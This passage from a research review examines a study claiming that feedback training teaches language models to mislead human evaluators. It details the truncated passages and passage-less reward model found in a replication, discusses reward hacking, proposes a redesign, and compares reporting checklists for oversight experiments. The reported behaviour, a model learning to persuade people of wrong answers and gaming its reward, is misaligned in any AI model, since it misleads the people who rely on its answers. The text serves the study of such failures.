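Chandna and colleagues found that the code cut each passage to its first 482 tokens (words or pieces of words). The average passage has about 5,000, so the model usually received about a tenth of it. Llama 2 can handle 4,096 tokens, which would cover most of an average passage. To estimate how often the cut removed necessary information, they gave GPT-4o the full and shortened passages and asked whether the short version still contained enough to answer the question. GPT-4o judged that it did not for 88.6% of the training questions and 86.4% of the validation questions. These estimates depend on one model's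 judgment, but GPT-4o answered at least 92% of the questions correctly from the full text, so they are probably close.

The reward model had a worse problem because it received only the question, the two answers and the trained model's response, without any of the passage. On most questions, therefore, the trained model could not determine the right answer and the reward model could not identify it, so the main thing training could improve was how good the arguments sounded.

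Chandna and colleagues write that the paper mentions neither problem. This is slightly unfair about the reward model, because a table in the paper's appendix lists that model's inputs without the passage. But the table also omits the passage from the trained model's inputs, even though that model received part of it. A reader would naturally assume that both omissions were for brevity.

Wen's team had tested its training code by training models with a perfect reward, based on the answer key. Accuracy improved, which the team took as a sign that the code worked. But this test bypassed the reward model, so it could not reveal that the reward model's input lacked the passage.

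### The rerun with full passages

Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full passage, switching to Llama 3.1 because it could read longer texts. They also had the model reason before choosing an answer, and wrote new prompts, including one to tell the reward model which quotations really appeared in the passage.

| Run | Model and prompts | Passage | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Llama 2, old prompts | Cut for the trained model, missing for the reward model | About 52% before, 50% after |
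| Corrected | Llama 3.1, new prompts | Full for both | 49% before, 72% after |
| Ablation | Llama 3.1, new prompts | Cut and missing, as in the original | Stayed near chance |
| Not run | Llama 2, old prompts | As much as the model can take | Unknown |

An ablation is a run that removes one change to see what it contributed. Here, the corrected run and the ablation differed only in whether the model had the passage. The model learned to answer correctly with the passage but could do little better than guess without it, which is good evidence that the passage matters for accuracy.

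The ablation is less clear about reward hacking, which Chandna and colleagues define as the reward rising while accuracy falls. With the new model and prompts, accuracy did not fall even when they restored both faults. Yet in their summary they attribute the original reward hacking "entirely" to those faults. Either the new model or prompts must also have made a difference, or the original fall was too small to mean much. Nobody has tested the new model and prompts separately.

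The definition is also too narrow to settle whether training taught models to mislead people. In the original study, accuracy fell by only about two points. If the reward rises while accuracy stays at chance, the model may still be learning to persuade without learning to be right, which is what worried Wen's team. The ablation could therefore have produced a misleading model too, but no one showed its answers to people.

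For the same reason, the corrected run does not show that its model was less persuasive when wrong. If people still approved 70% of its wrong answers, they would accept a wrong answer on about 20% of all questions (0.28 × 0.70), compared with 35% for a model that is wrong half the time. That would be an improvement, but each wrong answer would be as convincing as before.

Chandna and colleagues acknowledge that they reran only one of the three settings and recruited no participants. Each corrected run needed eight high-end processors for about three days, and they could do only one run at a time. They did not rerun the reading setting behind the 24.1-point figure, although its reward model also lacked the passage, both when it was trained on the human judgments and when it scored answers.

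Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the training for programming either. The training code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. But the reward came from running the program, so it did not depend on a reward model with missing information. They would be somewhat surprised if the cuts explained most of the programming result.

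### The original authors' reply

Wen's team replied in a section of the forum version, which Chandna and colleagues posted on 1 December 2025. The conference version omits the reply, and there appears to be no fuller public reply. The team stands by its claim and makes three main points.

- It never instructed or trained a model to deceive, or explicitly rewarded deception. The flaws in the reward were part of the design, and the effect on people was an unintended result.
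- Withholding the passage from the reward model imitated real raters, who do not have time to check a long text. Judges in the debate studies by Michael's and Khan's teams did not have the full story either.
- Cutting long texts is common in training software, and many companies cannot afford to train on full-length ones.

The first point is fair, since there is no sign that anyone set out to produce a deceptive model, and a flawed reward is not an instruction to lie. The reply also includes the concession that intention is a matter of degree.

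The comparison with the debate studies is weaker. Software checked the quotations in Khan's study, and in a debate an opponent who had read the whole story could challenge a false claim. Wen's reward model had neither protection, and the model it was scoring had usually seen only the opening of the passage. The people in Wen's study could at least search the passage for three minutes.

Cutting texts may well be common, but a developer who noticed that the model could not answer seven-eighths of its training questions would normally fix the problem. The reply also describes the study as a "model organism", meaning a system that researchers build to show a problem they want to study. The paper gave a different impression by contrasting its "standard, innocuous practices" with earlier work that had produced misleading models on purpose. If the missing information was part of the design, the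 paper should have said so prominently, because readers needed to know this to judge how far the result applies to ordinary training.

### Accurate judgments of faulty material

The faults arose before the human part of the study, so even perfect human data could not have revealed them. If a software error had given both lighthouse debaters only the first page of the story, the records of Dana's verdict, confidence and time would still be accurate, and the answer key would still be right. But the study would have measured debates between two models that did not know why the keeper switched off the beacon.

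The usual checks would miss this kind of error. Recalculating the percentages from the released decisions would give the same figures, and new judges reading the same transcripts would probably be right about as often. Peer reviewers also missed the faults in Wen's study, which appeared at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Another team found them by spending months using the code and starting model that Wen's team had released. Wen's team deserves credit for that release, because the same mistakes by a less open team could have gone unnoticed.

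Simple checks before the human study would probably have caught the problem. A team can print twenty prompts exactly as each model (including the reward model) receives them, and ask a colleague to answer the questions using only those prompts. The team can also count how often the model chooses each option, because something is wrong if it picks B almost nine times in ten when the correct answers are evenly split.

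### Which claims survive

| Claim | Where it stands |
|---|---|
| People approved more wrong outputs from these particular models after training | Survives, with weaker statistical evidence for programming |
| Optimising for human approval can give a model an incentive to mislead | Survives; Chandna and colleagues agree, and say it has happened in real products trained on user feedback |
| Feedback training does not make models more accurate on these reading questions | In serious doubt, because accuracy rose by 23 points with the full passage and a newer model |
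| Standard feedback training makes wrong answers about 24 points more convincing | Unsupported, because the training was not standard; the true effect could be much smaller |
| Training on a few easy tests produces programs that fool people | Plausible, but nobody has repeated it without the cuts |

Wen's reading experiments are best interpreted as showing that a model can learn to persuade when neither it nor its reward model has the information needed to find the truth. This finding is much narrower than the one in the abstract, but it is still worth knowing because developers sometimes train models on questions that raters cannot check.

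### What a repeat of the human part would need

A second team could start from the original models. Wen has posted the weights of a reading model online as *MisleadLM-QA*, and the trained programming model is available on a page named after the paper. Having new evaluators judge these models' outputs would repeat the original study's faults and would only test whether the first evaluators were unusual.

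To test whether the faults caused the effect on people, the team should train the same newer model twice with identical prompts, once with full passages and once with the original cuts and omissions. Readers would then judge answers from both versions under the original conditions, with three minutes per question and without knowing which version wrote each answer. The team should preregister how often readers approve wrong answers as the primary outcome.

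The comparison should use only questions that both versions get wrong. Otherwise the more accurate version would be judged mainly on its hardest questions, where people may be easier to fool. If one version is wrong 28% of the time and the other 50%, and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on about 14% of questions. The team would need about 270 such questions for an 80% chance of detecting a 12-point difference in false approvals, half the original effect. To find them, it would have to run both versions on about 1,900 questions, a step that needs no human judges.

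Adding an equal number of correct answers brings the total to 1,080 verdicts and prevents readers from succeeding by rejecting everything. At the original rates, this would take 54 hours of reading and cost about $2,400 if half the verdicts are correct. The calculation treats verdicts as independent, so the team should recruit somewhat more readers to allow for clustering. The team should also include answers from the model before feedback training, to measure whether training with full passages makes wrong answers more convincing at all.

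The programming experiment needs many more than ten evaluators and higher length limits for the problem descriptions and programs. A second team would also have to rebuild the initial training on example solutions, because the released code does not include it. Chandna and colleagues had to write their own version from descriptions Wen's team gave them.

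## Reporting checklists

Researchers could have reported many of the details missing from earlier studies in a sentence, such as which model wrote an argument or how many participants a team replaced. A reporting checklist reminds them to include such details. Several checklists cover related kinds of research, but nobody appears to have published one for oversight experiments. The template in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which came out of a research seminar, is the closest by name, but it is for documenting how people in organisations supervise AI systems in practice, not for reporting experiments.

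### What the existing checklists cover

*The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (2021), or HEDS, is a form by Shimorina and Belz for recording any single human evaluation in language research. *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) lists 20 of its questions. They cover how the team chose the outputs, the statistical power of the sample, the evaluators' background and training, what evaluators see, and how freely they can choose when and how fast to work. Researchers can answer most of the form before the study starts, so it also helps with planning. HEDS is for studies in which people rate a system's quality, but an oversight experiment also measures the people. None of the 20 questions covers the answer key or which side a model had to argue.

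*Position* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) contains a checklist for human baselines, the scores that developers cite when they call a model better than people. The team based its recommendations on research on measurement and AI evaluation, then used the checklist to review 115 baselines. According to the paper's lay summary, most of the comparisons were not very trustworthy. Many had too few people, or gave people and models tasks that were not really the same. The second fault can easily occur in oversight studies too. Recchia's team, for example, compared a model's single-letter answers with the verdicts people reached after an open chat.

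A more recent audit, *HumanVQA* (2026), found that reports often omit details of human baselines. It examined 101 reports on tests for models that interpret images. Of these, 49 included a human baseline, but only one gave the time limit and only one the screen resolution. The audit can't show whether the checklist by Wei's team helped, because it covered reports from before the checklist existed.

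*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a standard for developers' reports on their models' chemical and biological abilities. It requires reports to state how many people were in any human baseline, their qualifications, how the developer recruited them and what resources they could use. A developer without a human baseline must explain why. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from that spring with the standard and found noticeable gaps. The reports were weakest at providing example questions and describing how the testers had tried to get the best performance from the model.

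The 33 guidelines by Kelly and colleagues are for randomised trials of how AI affects people's performance. The team started from four established questions about any experiment: whether it measures what it is meant to measure, whether the treatment caused the difference, whether the result applies elsewhere, and whether the statistics support it. They added transparency as a fifth principle, with the four levels described earlier (disclosure, sharing, verification and repeatability). Researchers can make stronger causal claims when their study reaches a higher level.

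Several of these guidelines would improve oversight studies. Researchers should name one primary outcome, list the ways the experiment could fail before running it, state who knew which participants were in which group, and disclose any free access to models from a company whose product they are testing. Other guidelines need adapting because they assume a comparison between people with AI and people without it. One such guideline is that the control group should see the same screen with the AI features switched off. In a comparison of debate with consultancy, both groups use AI, so the equivalent rule is that the two screens should differ only in the procedure.

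Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues chose the items in *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* (2026) through a Delphi study, in which experts judge proposals over several rounds. First, 68 experts rated the candidate items. After revisions, 80 experts voted on which items to include, and 14 received the required majority of more than two-thirds. These items cover the model's purpose, exact version and settings, the prompts, memory between sessions, personal data, human checks on the output, code and funding.

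Eight other topics became optional items in the online version, *GUIDE-LLM*. They include conversation transcripts and ethical implications, the latter being where authors would report deception and debriefing. Making these items optional is a poor fit for oversight experiments, where the transcript is the evidence that judges saw, though it is reasonable for behavioural science as a whole, because many studies use a model only to label text. Feuerriegel and colleagues acknowledge that the vote may have left out items that are important only in some contexts.

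Researchers could also adopt the standards for clinical trials until AI safety has its own. CONSORT lists what a paper should report about a randomised trial, and SPIRIT lists what researchers should put in the protocol beforehand. Both have extensions for medical AI. CONSORT-AI adds 14 items, including the version of the system and how people interact with it, while SPIRIT-AI covers plans for handling updates. Kelly and colleagues want researchers to publish a completed checklist from one of these extensions, but note that both assume a medical setting and a treatment that stays the same. CONSORT's flow diagram may be the most useful part for oversight studies because it shows how many people entered each group, dropped out and remained in the analysis.

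The table compares these checklists with what a second team would need. It leaves out the two for human baselines, which apply to only one arm of an oversight study.

| Need | HEDS (20 questions) | Kelly and colleagues | *GUIDE-LLM* | CONSORT and SPIRIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypotheses | No | Yes, with direction and expected size | No | Yes |
| Baseline | Only the number of systems compared | Yes, with a reason for the choice | Optional | Yes |
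| Model version | No | Yes | Yes | In the AI extensions |
| Transcripts | No | Collected, but not clearly released | Optional | No |
| Judge decisions | How the team collected and processed them | Yes, as data on each participant | No | How to obtain the data |
| Participants | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, with a flow diagram |
| Consent to deception | One general question on ethics | Ethics approval and debriefing | Optional | Consent in general |
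| Deviations from the plan | No | Yes | Changes to prompts only | Yes |

The guidelines by Kelly's team cover the most topics, and *GUIDE-LLM* adds detail about the model. An oversight team that used both would need to answer four more questions.

- Who checked the answer key, and had they seen the results?
- How often did the model argue for a wrong answer, and did the judges know this?
- What text did each model and each judge actually receive?
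- If judges talked to the model live, what counted as a mistake by the model?

Answering the third question requires a complete prompt. Wen's team listed the inputs in its appendix, so it could honestly have ticked a box marked "inputs reported", but only a full prompt would have made the missing passage obvious.

### One paper, item by item

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* is a good paper to check because it is recent and has long appendices. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted a shorter version. The NeurIPS checklist has two questions about human participants. The first, printed in *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026), covers instructions, screenshots and pay. The second, printed in *ScAn-Bench* (2026), covers risks to participants, whether the researchers disclosed them, and ethics approval.

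The verdicts below apply to the human experiments as the extended paper describes them. The linked repository may fill some of the gaps.

| Item | What the paper reports | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Hypotheses | A research question, but no preregistration or predicted result | Missing |
| Primary outcome | Accuracy after the session, though the headline result is the change from before it | Unclear |
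| Sample size | A calculation giving a minimum of 200 people | Present |
| Baseline | Consultancy, and each judge's own earlier answer | Present |
| Assignment | Random assignment to subtopics, but no account of how people came to be in one procedure or another | Unclear |
| Model | Claude Opus 4.5, without a dated version, access dates or clear settings for the debaters | Partly present |
| Prompts | Full prompts for the debaters and consultants | Present |
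| Instructions to participants | A summary, with screenshots of a debate and of group discussions | Partly present |
| Transcripts | A link to data for all experiments, without stating whether this includes live conversations | Unclear |
| Judge decisions | The same link, without stating whether excluded responses are there | Unclear |
| Participants | Prolific users with English as a first language and a 95% approval rating; no country, age or education | Partly present |
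| Exclusions | About 690 people recruited and 507 kept, with reasons but no count for each reason or group | Partly present |
| Pay | Average hourly rate for each procedure, plus bonuses of unstated size | Present |
| Ethics approval and consent | Approval from a University of Buenos Aires committee and consent from everyone, but no approval number | Present |
| Concealment | People in group discussions did not know whether they were talking to humans or AI | Present |
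| Debriefing | Nothing | Missing |
| Deviations | No registered plan to compare with | Missing |
| Funding | Grants, and free credits for using Anthropic's models | Present |

An item marked "present" on a checklist can still be inadequate. In one study, the team chose its minimum sample to detect whether a procedure's effect depended on people's prior beliefs, but the paper doesn't report that test for human judges. The result in the abstract comes from a different test, so the sample-size calculation doesn't show that the sample was large enough for that result.

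The exclusions also need more explanation. The researchers dropped people who failed an attention check or finished in "a short time", but did not report the time limit. A script also removed people at random from groups where too many held the correct general belief or too many held the false one, taking them from the larger side. The consultancy group was still unbalanced, with 48 people holding the correct belief and 32 the false one, compared with 47 and 45 in the main debate group.

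This imbalance matters because people who began with the correct belief scored higher. If both beliefs counted equally in each group, debate's lead over consultancy in final accuracy would rise from about 9 points to 11. Random removal is probably harmless if the team did it before looking at the results, but the paper doesn't give the timing or the number removed. A flow diagram would give that number and might explain why the group sizes don't add up to the paper's total.

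The most important gap for participants is that the paper reports no debriefing. In the consultancy group, 41 of 80 people ended up choosing the false statement, as did 39 of 92 in the main debate group. Some may have left believing, for example, that nobody has ever built a supersonic passenger aircraft. The team may have sent everyone the correct answers without reporting it. The two NeurIPS questions would not have revealed the gap, because neither covers debriefing.

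The paper is still better documented than most of the human evaluations that ReproHum examined. A sentence or a small table would fill most of its gaps. A second reader might disagree with some of the verdicts, especially "partly present", so a journal that used such an audit should have two people do it independently.

### Whether checklists change what authors report

The most detailed evidence on reporting checklists comes from natural language processing. In *Reproducibility in NLP*, Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023) analysed 10,405 checklists from papers submitted to four conferences in 2020 and 2021. Authors had to answer "yes", "no" or "not applicable" to each item, but they did not have to include the information in the paper.

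Papers with more "yes" answers were generally accepted more often, but those with "yes" for every item were accepted less often than this trend would predict. Magnusson and colleagues suspect that some of these authors ticked "yes" for everything to get through the form. That seems likely, though nobody compared the answers with the papers.

NeurIPS 2019 provides more direct evidence of overclaiming. About 39% of authors reported that they had made their code available, but at least one reviewer confirmed this for only 28% of papers. In the four language conferences, 46% of authors reported a link to their code. If they overclaimed at the same rate, the true figure was about a third.

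Authors who truthfully answered "no" to a checklist item often faced little consequence, so they had only a weak reason to report more. Reviewers rated papers with code as more reproducible, but the conferences accepted papers with and without code at nearly the same rate. About one in 11 papers that collected new data neither described how the data was collected nor made it available. The conferences accepted 29% of these, compared with 39% of all papers in the analysis.

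Magnusson and colleagues found signs that reporting, including of summary statistics, improved after the checklist was introduced, and that progress may then have stalled. The improvement is uncertain because they compared papers checked by hand with authors' own later answers. If authors overclaimed, reporting would appear to improve even if nothing had changed. In 2025, the ReproNLP organisers complained about missing information, which also suggests that any improvement was limited.

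Medicine has used CONSORT for decades, but reporting is still incomplete. Kelly and colleagues describe poor documentation of how trials assign people to groups as a common failing, although CONSORT covers this basic item. Reporting might still have been worse without CONSORT.

Checklists probably help a little when authors only have to tick boxes, and more when someone checks the answers. A conference could test this by randomly giving half its authors a yes-or-no form and the other half a form that requires a page number for each answer. Assessors who didn't know which form an author had used could then count how many of the checklist items each paper actually reported.

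### Box-ticking, cost and exploratory work

The evidence from conferences supports the objection that authors tick boxes without thinking. The best response is to have the form ask for a page number instead of a "yes", which takes a second to write and is hard to challenge. With a page number, readers can find the information or see that it is missing. Journals should also publish the completed form. The language conferences showed the answers to reviewers but did not release them with the papers, so later readers couldn't point out errors.

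Even an accurately completed checklist can make a weak study seem more credible than it is. Kelly and colleagues write that "a perfectly transparent study with serious validity problems transparently produces the wrong answer". Reviewers should therefore use a completed checklist to look for possible problems, not to score the study.

Reporting guidelines are usually easier for small teams to follow than design guidelines. Reporting the number of exclusions takes a few minutes, but recruiting enough people to compare subgroups, or building a dashboard to monitor data quality during the study, can take months and cost more than the rest of the experiment. A small team can reasonably skip the expensive steps if it reports that it did so, which is all that Level 1 requires. Extra time can also reduce the burden, and Magnusson and colleagues recommend letting authors submit code and appendices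 a week after the main deadline, when they are under less pressure.

Some researchers worry that checklists will push exploratory studies into a format designed for confirmatory ones, leading authors to invent hypotheses to fill the space. A good form avoids this by accepting "none" as an answer. Kelly and colleagues include "exploratory" among the descriptions authors can use in an abstract, and *GUIDE-LLM* lets authors mark an item as not applicable and explain why.

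Exploratory studies may benefit most from complete records, because they usually have no registered plan for others to consult. The New York University team that abandoned its code-reading debates after two small pilots could have listed its model, prompts, questions and judges on a checklist without stating a hypothesis. Another team could use such a record to avoid the same obstacles.
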